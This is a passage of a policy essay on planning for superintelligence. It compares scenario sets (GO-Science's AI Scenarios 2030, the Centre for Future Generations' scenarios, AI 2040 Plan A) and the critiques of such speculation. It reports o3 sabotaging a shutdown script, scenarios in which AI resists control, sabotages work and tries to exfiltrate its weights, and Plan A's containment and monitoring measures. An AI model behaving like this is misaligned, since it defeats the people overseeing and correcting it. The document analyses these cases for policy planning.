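The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the objection about speculation is a distraction. She argued that people should concentrate on whatever does the most good, and that an unlikely event can deserve more effort than a likely one. For example, a 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, while a 90% chance of one that kills a thousand is an expected loss of 900. Roache also warned that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

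This is a good answer to anyone who refuses to discuss superintelligence at all. It is a weaker defence of a plan that skips the condition, because the calculation relies on the 1% figure, which must itself be justified.

Grunwald (2010) accepts speculation as a way to explore what people value and how they understand themselves, but wants someone to examine the assumptions first. He does not consider this exploration applied ethics, which would tell people what to do. An official could therefore use a superintelligence scenario to discover that nobody knows which minister may switch off a government AI system, but would need further evidence to justify a detailed rule for 2035.

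How far Nordmann's criticism applies also depends on how a planner uses ideas about the future. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, distinguishes people who predict a future, people who choose one and work towards it, people who explore several, and people who examine the futures that others describe. The criticism applies much more strongly to AI 2027's dated chart, which was a prediction, than to the five possibilities GO-Science explored. Urueña thinks the criticism strengthens the case for examining other people's futures by openly debating how plausible and desirable they are.

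Nordmann would even allow that kind of work on superintelligence. He says a future is worth debating if it is used to justify research that somebody is funding now, and several AI companies name superintelligence as their goal. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar suggests starting from the companies' own visions. He argues that a laboratory aiming to build an aligned superintelligence without considering how a democracy would control it is already putting democratic freedoms at risk. One can make that criticism without believing the laboratory will succeed.

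Nordmann's method has held up better than his list of incredible futures. The list included Nick Bostrom's 2006 warning that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption. Nordmann compared this to creationists' argument that biologists must give creationism equal standing because they lack absolute proof of evolution. He was right that uncertainty about one view is not evidence for its rival. But twenty years later planners have evidence, in the form of measured progress, and his demand that they argue about evidence rather than uncertainty still holds.

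In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed what the feared AI would depend on, such as chips, investment, infrastructure or politics, yet many gave probabilities or dates. One exception, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow any runaway growth. The review, based on a journal search in September 2024, left out the reports and essays where much of the policy debate takes place, so it is better evidence about academic writing than about government plans.

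### Three alleged fallacies

In 2025 Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called AGI a myth. He argued that the idea rests on three fallacies: that a machine's abilities can become unlimited in scope, that machines will have goals and desires like a person's, and that enough intelligence gives a machine unlimited power.

Mueller is right that no existing system can do everything. Models that excel at mathematics still do worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But general ability is less mythical than it was. Lazar recalls that, as recently as 2022, a model could beat anyone at chess or Go but could not pick up a new game without playing itself millions of times. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and draft a contract. Most measures also assume much less than an AI that can do everything. A hospital that keeps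 offline copies of its records need only assume that an AI can find and exploit software flaws quickly. Planners need to assume a very general AI only for questions that depend on generality, such as whether people who lose one kind of work could move to another.

A system can resist people without any human-like desire, so controls are needed even though the charge of anthropomorphism is fair against scenarios in which a machine resents its makers. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer might shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Palisade suggested that training may have rewarded solving problems more than following instructions. A planner has to assume only that a capable system will sometimes cause harm that nobody intended,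 or that a person will direct it to cause harm.

Mueller's point about power is the most useful to planners. An AI that discovers a quantum attack on encryption, as Anthropic's models did in November, still needs a quantum computer to run it. Planners most need to know what the system can reach, and a scenario that jumps from "more intelligent" to "in control" leaves that out. People grant much of that access when they connect AI to email, payments and industrial equipment, so they can also limit it.

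Mueller's arguments therefore defeat some scenarios and leave the general idea standing. Nothing in the definition of superintelligence requires desires or unlimited power.

### Inevitability and normal technology

AlgorithmWatch objects to technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a fixed path whatever people decide, rather than to the concept of AGI. Loi and colleagues accuse AI's leading proponents of holding this belief. They argue that assuming AGI will exist constrains every other policy, when its existence should itself be something policy can promote or avoid. They would rather ask what kinds of AI people want, who should develop them and under what limits.

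A good test of a plan is whether it considers slowing or refusing development. A plan that covers emergency powers, retraining and the sharing of benefits but omits this option assumes, without saying so, that development will go ahead. How serious the omission is depends on who is planning. Denmark can do little about what laboratories in California or Beijing build, so it can reasonably treat superintelligence as an outside event, much as Shell treated the price of oil. The US government can regulate many of the leading developers, so the same assumption in its plans is an evasion.

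The objection does not apply to everyone who takes superintelligence seriously. More than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action to prevent its uncontrolled development, which would be pointless if they thought nobody could stop it. Planning does not require an overall prediction either. Lazar recommends assuming a particular advance and asking which of its features would make good or bad outcomes more likely in the world as it is. For example, AI agents that act for their users would enter an economy in which a few large platforms already have great power, and would tend to concentrate that power further. A government could respond to this hazard by changing the rules for platforms.

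Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject superintelligence as a basis for policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. A new method has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work before they benefit much. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of shock. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A government that restricted advanced AI to a few licensed companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find flaws and build defences.

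Lazar replies that AI can spread faster than electricity did, because firms already run compatible software and a developer can reach billions of people with an update. Some sectors will still adopt AI slowly, but others could receive very powerful systems almost overnight. For example, a hospital may take years to change its procedures, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

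Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), placing themselves between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which agrees with METR's findings. They urge institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defence.

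The camps disagree less in practice than in theory. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), people from both sides recommend that governments require developer transparency and independent audits, and build their own capacity to track AI. They also want to keep AI from running critical systems on its own or repeatedly improving itself without monitoring. A government can start on these measures without deciding who is right about superintelligence.

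The remaining disagreement is about whether resilience would be enough. A city recovers from a power cut because engineers notice the fault, understand it and repair it before the next one. Resilience against AI also depends on people being able to tell what went wrong, and a superintelligence might take that ability away.

### Learning from a case nobody predicts

An extreme case can be informative even if nobody expects it to happen. Philosophers study knowledge by imagining Descartes' demon, which deceives a person about everything they perceive. Nordmann approves of this thought experiment because philosophers don't take the demon seriously enough to believe in it. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, adds that speculation can raise questions about a technology that might otherwise go unasked.

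*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses superintelligence as a scenario and explicitly makes no prediction about it. Rost argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow the reasons offered for it. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if no one has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, and citizens can control a power only if they can tell when it is abusing them. Joseph Raz allows people to defer to an authority whose reasoning they can't follow, but they must still be able to judge its record.

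Central banks show how this works when the gap is modest. Few legislators could set interest rates, but they can read the bank's minutes, question its governor with help from their own economists, and appoint someone else. These checks are largely independent, so a secretive bank may still have to answer questions and its governor may still lose the job.

Rost then imagines a superintelligence with a narrow constitutional role, such as monitoring treaty compliance. It tries to do its job, human institutions can override it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Even then, Rost finds structural failures on four of six standards. Two look fixable by better design, because several competing systems could avoid a single point of failure and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and freedom from domination, need new political theory.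 The checks also start to fail together, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the system does.

If three checks each miss one bad decision in ten and fail independently, one bad decision in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same decisions because the staff cannot understand them, one in ten gets past, which is a hundred times as many.

An obvious objection is that Rost assumes the conclusion, since theories that require understanding will reject a ruler whom nobody understands. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for real institutions. That shows the standards are reasonable, but most of the negative result still follows from how wide a gap Rost assumes between humans and a superintelligence. Rost also expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be beyond human understanding, but that may not be true in every domain. For example,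 people can verify a computer-checked proof that they could never have found. Rost's argument is strongest for decisions about whose interests should come first, which are much harder to verify.

The point about shared dependence is useful to planners today. Suppose a regulator relies on a developer's safety report, an outside audit and its own inspectors. If all three draw on the same few specialists, or use the same AI model to read the code, the regulator has something closer to one check than three. The regulator can find that out this year and hire differently, whether or not superintelligence is ever developed.

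According to Lazar, moral and political theory makes a related assumption, that people are roughly equal and mutually vulnerable. Software agents could copy and merge themselves, so "one person, one vote" would stop making sense if such agents counted as persons.

*Proleptic Epistemology for Societal Impacts of AGI*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turns the method into a general programme. It proposes assuming that a future has already happened and looking back to see which features of the present made it possible. It applies this to power structures, labour, popular sovereignty and political agency. It argues that foresight treats these as separate risks, while looking back shows them as stages of one path that ends with those in power no longer needing the people they govern.

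A planner might imagine a government in 2040 that collects most of its revenue from a few AI companies. Looking back from there, the planner might notice that today's dependence on wage taxes gives ordinary people influence, because a government that needs its workers has a reason to listen to them. This is a real insight about the present, but the method also deliberately involves Nordmann's slide, since someone who assumes the ending can make almost any present fact look like a step towards it. The planner can test for this by also assuming the opposite ending, in which AI has made workers more valuable and governments more responsive by 2040. If today's tax system looks like a first step towards both endings, it is not evidence for either.

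### Checks for any plan

These arguments suggest three checks that a reader can run on a plan in an afternoon.

The first check is whether the plan gives evidence that its scenario might come true. Rewriting the sentence that the plan depends on with "if" and "would" shows which condition needs that evidence. A measured trend counts if the paper also discusses what could stop it, but the fact that nobody can rule out the scenario doesn't. A paper that offers the scenario only as a thought experiment can skip this check, but then it can't use the scenario to justify a large budget.

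The next test is whether the plan explains what the AI can do, what it has access to, how harm follows and how the measure would interrupt it. In 2007 Nordmann mentioned a proposal to rewrite criminal codes so that courts could hold machines responsible. That proposal fails the test unless its supporters can explain what punishment would do to a machine and why holding the owner liable would not be enough. The proposed agreement between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence passes, because its supporters explain why the winner of a race to build it would refuse to share later.

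The final check is whether a measure would still make sense if superintelligence never arrived. The hospital's offline backups would, because criminals already attack hospitals. The sharing agreement would lose most of its purpose, though it would require little beyond the diplomats' time. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies could leave a country worse off. A measure that fails this check may still be justified, but its supporters then have to show that it passes the break-even test.

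## Specifying the capability and building a set of scenarios

A plan has to explain how an AI could cause harm and how a measure would stop it, and nobody can do that for a system described only as "superintelligent". The word doesn't specify how many copies are running, what they can access or whether anyone can switch them off, and those facts often matter more to a planner than how intelligent the system is.

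### Eight values to state

A planner can replace the word with values for eight features. The table does this for two imaginary systems, both of which are superintelligences.

| Feature | What to state | Sealed adviser | Open swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Which kinds of task, with exceptions | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Margin over experts | How far ahead, and where | Solves problems that defeat the best teams | Solves problems that defeat the best teams |
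| Autonomy | How long it works without instructions | Answers one question, then stops | Pursues goals for months |
| Speed | Pace compared with an expert | The same | Ten times faster |
| Number of copies | How many run at once | 200 | 1 million |
| Access | Which data, accounts and equipment | None; 50 officials submit questions | Email, payments, cloud servers, grid software |
| Controllability | Whether it obeys, and who can stop it | Staff can cut the power | Runs on servers in 30 countries |
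| Physical reach | What it can move or make | Only what people build on its advice | Factory robots, drones, laboratories that take online orders |

The two systems are equally clever, but they do very different amounts of work. A copy that runs continuously works 168 hours a week, compared with about 40 for a person, so the adviser's 200 copies do the work of 840 full-time experts. The swarm's copies do the work of 42 million, which is more people than are employed in the UK.

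A government with the sealed adviser mostly has to decide who may ask it questions, how to check answers that no expert could have produced, and how to stop a minister from using it to stay in power. A government facing the swarm needs ways to find the copies, close their accounts and run hospitals without the network. Neither plan would work for the other system, because offline backups would not stop a minister from misusing the adviser, and vetting questions would not stop a swarm that acts without being asked.

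These values can change during a scenario. An AI with access to payments can rent servers and run more copies of itself, and one that talks to staff may persuade them to give it more access. A specification should therefore give starting values, say how the AI or its users could change them, and use measurable terms where possible. Readers may disagree about whether a system is "highly autonomous", but they can check whether it completes tasks that take an expert a month, without help and with an 80% success rate.

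### How GO-Science built its set

Planners don't know which future is coming, so they need more than one specification. The UK's *AI Scenarios 2030* is the most detailed government example. GO-Science built the first edition in 2023 with more than 70 experts, looking for factors that were both very important to the future of AI and very hard to predict. It chose five of these "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each one it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

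The team then checked every pair of outcomes and removed combinations that contained an inconsistent pair. If the team had decided, for example, that the weakest AI could not coexist with the widest adoption, it would have removed all eight combinations that contain both. This process left 13 of the 32 combinations, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. Because they did not vote on likelihood, the result does not show that these five are the most likely.

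For the June 2026 edition, GO-Science kept the method but rewrote the evidence and the scenario narratives. It made labour displacement a separate uncertainty from adoption, because a technology can spread widely without replacing workers. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each of the resulting six uncertainties.

The ends of these scales are the most extreme outcomes that GO-Science finds plausible for 2030. It expects AI to improve even if research slows sharply, because companies will keep finding ways to build existing models into products. A capability score of 1 therefore describes AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. This AI writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant, but struggles with long, open-ended work. Similarly, a 1 for adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 for security allows some malicious use.

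No scenario, then, tests a policy against a 2030 in which AI has not advanced. Even a 5, the top of the scale, falls short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since the AI has a large lead only in some domains. The bottom of the scale may already be out of date, because it describes AI that cannot drive scientific breakthroughs on its own, and AI has since solved open problems in research mathematics.

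GO-Science had a good reason to leave UK government policy out of its scenarios. If a scenario already contained a successful British AI law, an official who tested that law against it would learn only that the writers had assumed success. The scenarios do include what other governments do, which is hard to separate from British policy. In one scenario, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the UK, agree on safety standards. An official testing British diplomacy against that scenario should first ask how much of the diplomacy it already includes.

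### The five scenarios

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can be good or bad. A 5 for access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best systems, while a 5 for labour displacement means AI mostly replaces workers.

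In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short, and a fall in the market reduces economic growth for a while. Organisations use AI cautiously, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. Open Frontier has the same level of capability, but models that anyone can download have almost caught up with the best commercial ones. Businesses adopt them because they are cheap, and so do criminals, who use them to run hacking campaigns lasting weeks. Some systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

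In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and completes work that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Serious accidents have pushed developers to make it safer, and people stay involved in most decisions. In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is equally capable, but two American companies control the leading systems, firms hand whole projects to AI, and most of the profits leave the UK.

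The first four scenarios form two pairs with equal capability within each pair, so an official can separate the effect of capability from the effects of other factors. If a cybersecurity policy works in Slow Burn but fails in Open Frontier, the cause must be a difference other than capability, such as who has access to the AI.

### Take-Off

Take-Off has no such counterpart. From 2029, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, because automated AI research has set off rapid self-improvement. The AI compresses decades of scientific progress into years. Its lead is largest in software, cybersecurity and AI research itself. It learns continuously, rarely makes errors, pursues goals over any length of time and coordinates with other AI systems too fast for people to supervise directly. Robots guided by AI handle complex work in many industries.

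The leading American developers have merged into a partnership with the US government, which directs millions of AI "remote workers". The government uses each new system first, gives its Five Eyes allies limited access several months later and allows a public release several months after that. China has nationalised its own AI industry and is close behind. The rivalry is as tense as the Cold War, because even a small lead might let one side disable the other's defences through cyberattacks. Both sides cut corners on safety, and the UK has lost much of its influence.

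Training has also given the leading system goals that nobody intended, including resisting human control. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights to an outside server, but developers treat the incident as isolated, and their fixes seem to work. By 2030 the system controls a significant part of the country's critical infrastructure. The economy is growing as fast as it did in the post-war boom, but unemployment is higher than in a recession.

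GO-Science adds that by 2040 such a system might disrupt infrastructure, manipulate powerful people or, at worst, threaten human existence. The earlier part of the Take-Off scenario is the most useful, because officials never get an obvious warning. A plan that starts only once they confirm that an AI is deceiving them would never start in this scenario.

Of the eight features, the scenario clearly specifies breadth, margin and autonomy, but it gives no figure for speed and does not list the critical systems. GO-Science kept the set of scenarios broad so that each department could fill in such details. An energy department, for example, would have to decide whether the AI balances the electricity grid or only forecasts demand, and its emergency plan would differ greatly between the two.

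### What changed between the editions

Every scenario changed, and an annex to the new edition explains why:

- "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, because GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Its adoption score fell from 2 to 1. The annex also says that access rose from 1 to 2, although the scenario itself gives it a 3.
- "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier. Its capability score fell from 3 to 1, so it now represents a slowdown, and the text says more about the benefits of open models.
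- "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy. Adoption rose from 3 to 5, since AI cannot displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it.
- "AI on a Knife Edge" became Take-Off and absorbed much of another scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI". Its safety score fell from 4 to 1 and its cooperation score from 2 to 1.
- Augmented Growth is new. GO-Science added it to balance risks with opportunities.

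The fall in Take-Off's safety score matters most for anyone planning around very capable AI. The lower score makes the scenario more coherent, since a 4 for safety fit poorly with a story about AI that pursues the wrong goals. But it also pairs the highest capability with the lowest security, and the new set has no scenario in which AI that capable does what its operators want.

### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

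Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used a similar method at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They began with 25 parameters that might change major decisions about AI and kept nine. They dropped the others mainly because those cause, or result from, the ones they kept. For example, they dropped job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. GO-Science instead gave labour displacement its own scale. This makes its scales more convenient for an employment ministry, but two of the six tend to move together.

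Each of the nine parameters is a yes-or-no condition defined precisely enough to check. "Automated AI R&D" means AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. "Powerful open-weight models" means anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. A safety agreement counts only if it is binding and includes at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the EU and China.

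Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The Centre for Future Generations describes four of the rules used for this, which on their own would leave 210 worlds. The team then grouped similar worlds into ten main stories. Much of the narrowing therefore depended on its view of which differences matter to policymakers. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on the drafts.

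The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates. In Plateau, progress slows as good training data runs out. In Big AI, a few companies sell capable agents and gain great power. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident slows development. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete, and in Take-off, AI speeds up its own development.

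Plateau's two endings show how much can depend on one event. The leading company bets on a training run five times larger than any previously used for a public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors flee, and society has time to adapt to useful, cheap AI. In the other, it succeeds. Four months later, a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download. Hackers strip out its safeguards by December 2027, and a wave of automated attacks follows. A European cybersecurity agency can compare the two endings to see which of its preparations depend on the result of that training run.

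### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and known as Plan A, is one long story about what the group behind AI 2027 thinks governments should do. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China act to delay it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project wants to slow research, make AI laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

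The Japanese technology news site ITmedia summarises the timetable. In 2029 the United States and China stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. Over the next five years the consortium gradually lets AI reach the level of top human experts, then holds it there until 2039 while researchers work out how to make AI reliably honest and safe. From 2040 the consortium relaxes the limit.

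The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal depends on inspection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who did some of the project's writing, sets out the steps. The governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them into licensed data centres that both sides can audit. The project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the rest would need more than a decade to build a decisive military AI with them. The hidden chips are one reason the pause cannot last indefinitely. Arms treaties also tend to lapse, and better chips and methods will eventually let smaller groups train dangerous models.

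Plan A also shows how one value in a specification can decide a plan. During the 2030s its AI is about as capable as the greatest human experts, and the safety plan is to contain it. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the AI does, and people review anything suspicious. The project doesn't expect these precautions to hold a superintelligence, so the plan for 2040 requires AI that people can trust without containment. Even if the AI's breadth, number of copies and access stayed the same, a larger margin over experts would make the guards and searches inadequate.

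According to Semafor, people who favour faster AI development have dismissed the fear behind calls for a delay. Others want stricter measures than a delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping development until superintelligence can be built safely. It accepts that this would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and impose costs on industry. It includes the full text of a sample treaty, which sets out exactly what governments would have to do. A story like Plan A is vaguer about obligations but follows what governments might do after they sign.

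### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, written before Plan A, explains why the group uses stories to test policies. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each point the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every government, company and leader has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing.

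Beating China to AGI could lead to very different worlds, depending on what the United States does with its lead. If it wins by a year, China will start a crash programme, and the scenario writer has to decide whether the United States sabotages that programme, offers China a deal or simply enjoys faster economic growth.

The method can also show that a policy addresses a different problem from the one in the scenario. Making AI companies legally liable for harm may prevent some reckless products. But suppose a company suspects that its AI has the wrong goals, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must choose between continuing and losing its lead, and the prospect of a lawsuit years later may not change its decision. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could still help in other situations. Its test for a modest policy is to write a story in which the policy matters,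 then ask how likely the story is and how contrived its events had to be.

The project found a flaw in its plan this way. The plan called for the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could program better than any human. A reliable agreement needs technology that lets each side check what the other's data centres are doing, and much of that technology did not exist. The writers went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, and they changed what they wanted governments to do now.

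Astral Codex Ten puts the development time at one to two years. If the governments started work only when they agreed the pause in 2029, the technology would be ready in 2030 or 2031, around or after the date when superintelligence arrives in the story without a deal. They would need to start by 2027 to be safe. The lead-time test from cryptography applies here too, and a list of policies without dates would have hidden the problem.

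Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the remaining problem is political. Inspectors can show whether a country has broken an agreement, but they can't give the country a reason to stay in it as technology, leaders and relative power change. Both sides would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring devices and the first declarations of how many chips each owns. Plan A does give China a reason to join, since China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, but that reason weakens if China catches up.

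Plan A also applies its equilibrium test unevenly. It assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries act in their own interests. A commenter on the project's announcement noted that it leaves out the possibility that a president might nationalise AI companies if voters fear AI and dislike the companies that make it. Plan A shows that its steps could fit together if Washington wanted them to, but not whether Washington would want them. Because it tells only one story, it also can't show how the plan would perform in other futures.

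### How a set goes wrong

A set of scenarios can mislead even if each scenario in it is sound. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to list what emergency services must be able to do. Twelve concerned terrorism, and Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this skewed the list. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. A measure useful only against terrorists would have worked in 80% of the scenarios, and one useful in every natural disaster in only 20%, although hurricanes hit the United States in most years.

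British pandemic planning failed in a different way. Planners built their preparations around an influenza pandemic, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. They did not anticipate a virus that spreads from people without symptoms, as the COVID-19 virus does. Isolating people who feel ill is much less effective against such a virus. Adding ten more influenza scenarios with different death rates would have made the plans look thoroughly tested without closing that gap.

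Much AI planning assumes that building very powerful AI takes enormous data centres, which governments can find, and Plan A depends on this. If someone found a way to train dangerous AI on a university's computers, inspectors could watch every large data centre and still miss it. Planners will get no warning of this possibility from a set of scenarios that varies the politics, the economics and the speed of progress but never this assumption.

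Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing the dimensions in advance and writing a scenario for every combination. They use three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios for each type of threat. The choice of dimensions can still be biased, but critics can see which ones were chosen and propose others. Their set leans towards Take-Off, as they acknowledge. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the more severe one. That suits planning for emergencies, but a ministry deciding how to train teachers would need milder scenarios too.

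### Finding the skew

A reader can find many gaps by putting a set into a table like the one above and looking for values that always appear together. In the UK set, the most capable AI appears only in Take-Off, which also has the least security and the least cooperation. If a policy fails in that scenario, a reader can't tell whether the cause is the AI's ability, its hidden goals or the arms race. The set has no scenario for the world that Plan A aims for, with very capable AI and close cooperation between the United States and China. It also lacks a world with very capable AI that few organisations use, which GO-Science itself says is possible. An official can write a missing scenario in a page by changing one score and asking what else would have to change.

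The combinations that builders leave out also affect what a scenario set can show. The Centre for Future Generations excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it considered futures with misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of stories, not because it thought the excluded futures unlikely. This removed 128 of the 512 possible worlds. The centre's stories do contain harmless open models, but these are mostly older or smaller ones. An official who used the set to decide whether to ban powerful open models would therefore see the harms of allowing them far more clearly than the benefits. Because the centre states the omission, the official can correct for it with GO-Science's Open Frontier, which includes both.

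Undeclared omissions are harder to find. The centre also discarded worlds in which one developer leads all others by at least a year and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, unless a global safety agreement exists. This rule removes the future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead, because both conditions, which look contradictory, are then literally true.

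Users can skew a set of scenarios after publication by dropping some of them. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off from GO-Science's set, because it treated advanced AI as a given. This let it examine how hospitals would cope with very capable systems, but it could no longer test whether a costly plan to redesign care around AI would still make sense if AI progress slowed. It also lost Open Frontier, the only scenario in which hospitals could easily run a leading model on their own computers and keep patients' records on site.

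Agreement between scenario sets is weaker evidence if the same people helped build them. Two members of the AI Futures Project advised the Centre for Future Generations, and at least two of the centre's other advisers also advised GO-Science. If all three groups describe an arms race between the United States and China, they should count as fewer than three independent sources.

Sets of scenarios also become skewed with age. The centre finished its five scenarios in April 2025, and in one of them, Plateau, AI progress levels off by late 2026. METR's measurements show that AI continued to improve rapidly through 2026. An official who still uses all five will think that the set covers slow progress, but Plateau has already diverged from events. Its replacement would have to start from the AI of December 2026 and explain what slows progress after that.

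## Attaching probabilities or leaving them out

*AI Scenarios 2030* does not assign probabilities to its five scenarios. GO-Science treats the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. It argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Elsewhere in the same government, however, a department that wants a hazard on the National Risk Register must state how likely it is.

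### Two British practices

An official who receives five scenarios without probabilities still has to divide one budget among them. The easiest way is to treat them alike, which gives Take-Off a weight of 20% that nobody chose. If the official ranks measures by the share of scenarios in which they help, a measure that helps in Transformation Economy and Take-Off scores two out of five. If GO-Science had merged Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which have the same level of capability, that measure would score two out of four without any new evidence about AI. Mengesha and colleagues leave weights out of their method and admit that the choice of scenarios then acts as the weighting.

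Evidence can also change the odds more than GO-Science acknowledges. METR's measurements during 2026 made a plateau by the end of that year look much less likely, and an official who has not assigned probabilities has no estimate in which to record that change.

The National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment. For each risk, a department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after discounting highly unlikely variations. It then estimates the chance that this scenario happens at least once in a set period. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each score also has a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence. The lowest of the five likelihood bands covers everything below 0.2%, so risks of 1 in 600 and 1 in 600,000 look the same on the chart.

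An older guide to the assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), set a stricter entry test. A risk needed a credible possibility of occurring within two years, which generally meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. An attack could qualify instead if credible evidence showed that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable. Officials put risks that fell short, or that they lacked the evidence to assess, "under review". The guide wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 into 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. This hundredfold error is easy to miss because few readers have a feel for numbers this small.

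Mengesha and colleagues criticise the assessment for excluding risks on these grounds, but the UK government has since changed the assessment period. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards and a two-year period for malicious risks, because malicious threats change faster.

For AI, a short horizon and the demand for evidence are bigger obstacles than the 1 in 100,000 floor. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record on past questions) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Even the lower figure, spread evenly over 78 years, comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the floor. But most of that risk may lie decades away, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to count as evidence.

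The register can include a likelihood for an unknown threat when similar ones have happened before. It gives a pandemic from a pathogen not yet identified, "disease X", a likelihood of 5–25%. Officials can defend that range because past pandemics give them a base rate, meaning how often such events have occurred.

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that wears away at the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks and uses foresight methods because it considers probabilistic assessment "less effective" for them. Departments must also show how AI makes sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks worse. This approach works for an AI that helps criminals do what they already do, but it works badly for a new kind of emergency, such as a developer's unreleased model copying itself onto rented servers. That would be neither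 a slow erosion nor a worse version of an emergency the government already lists.

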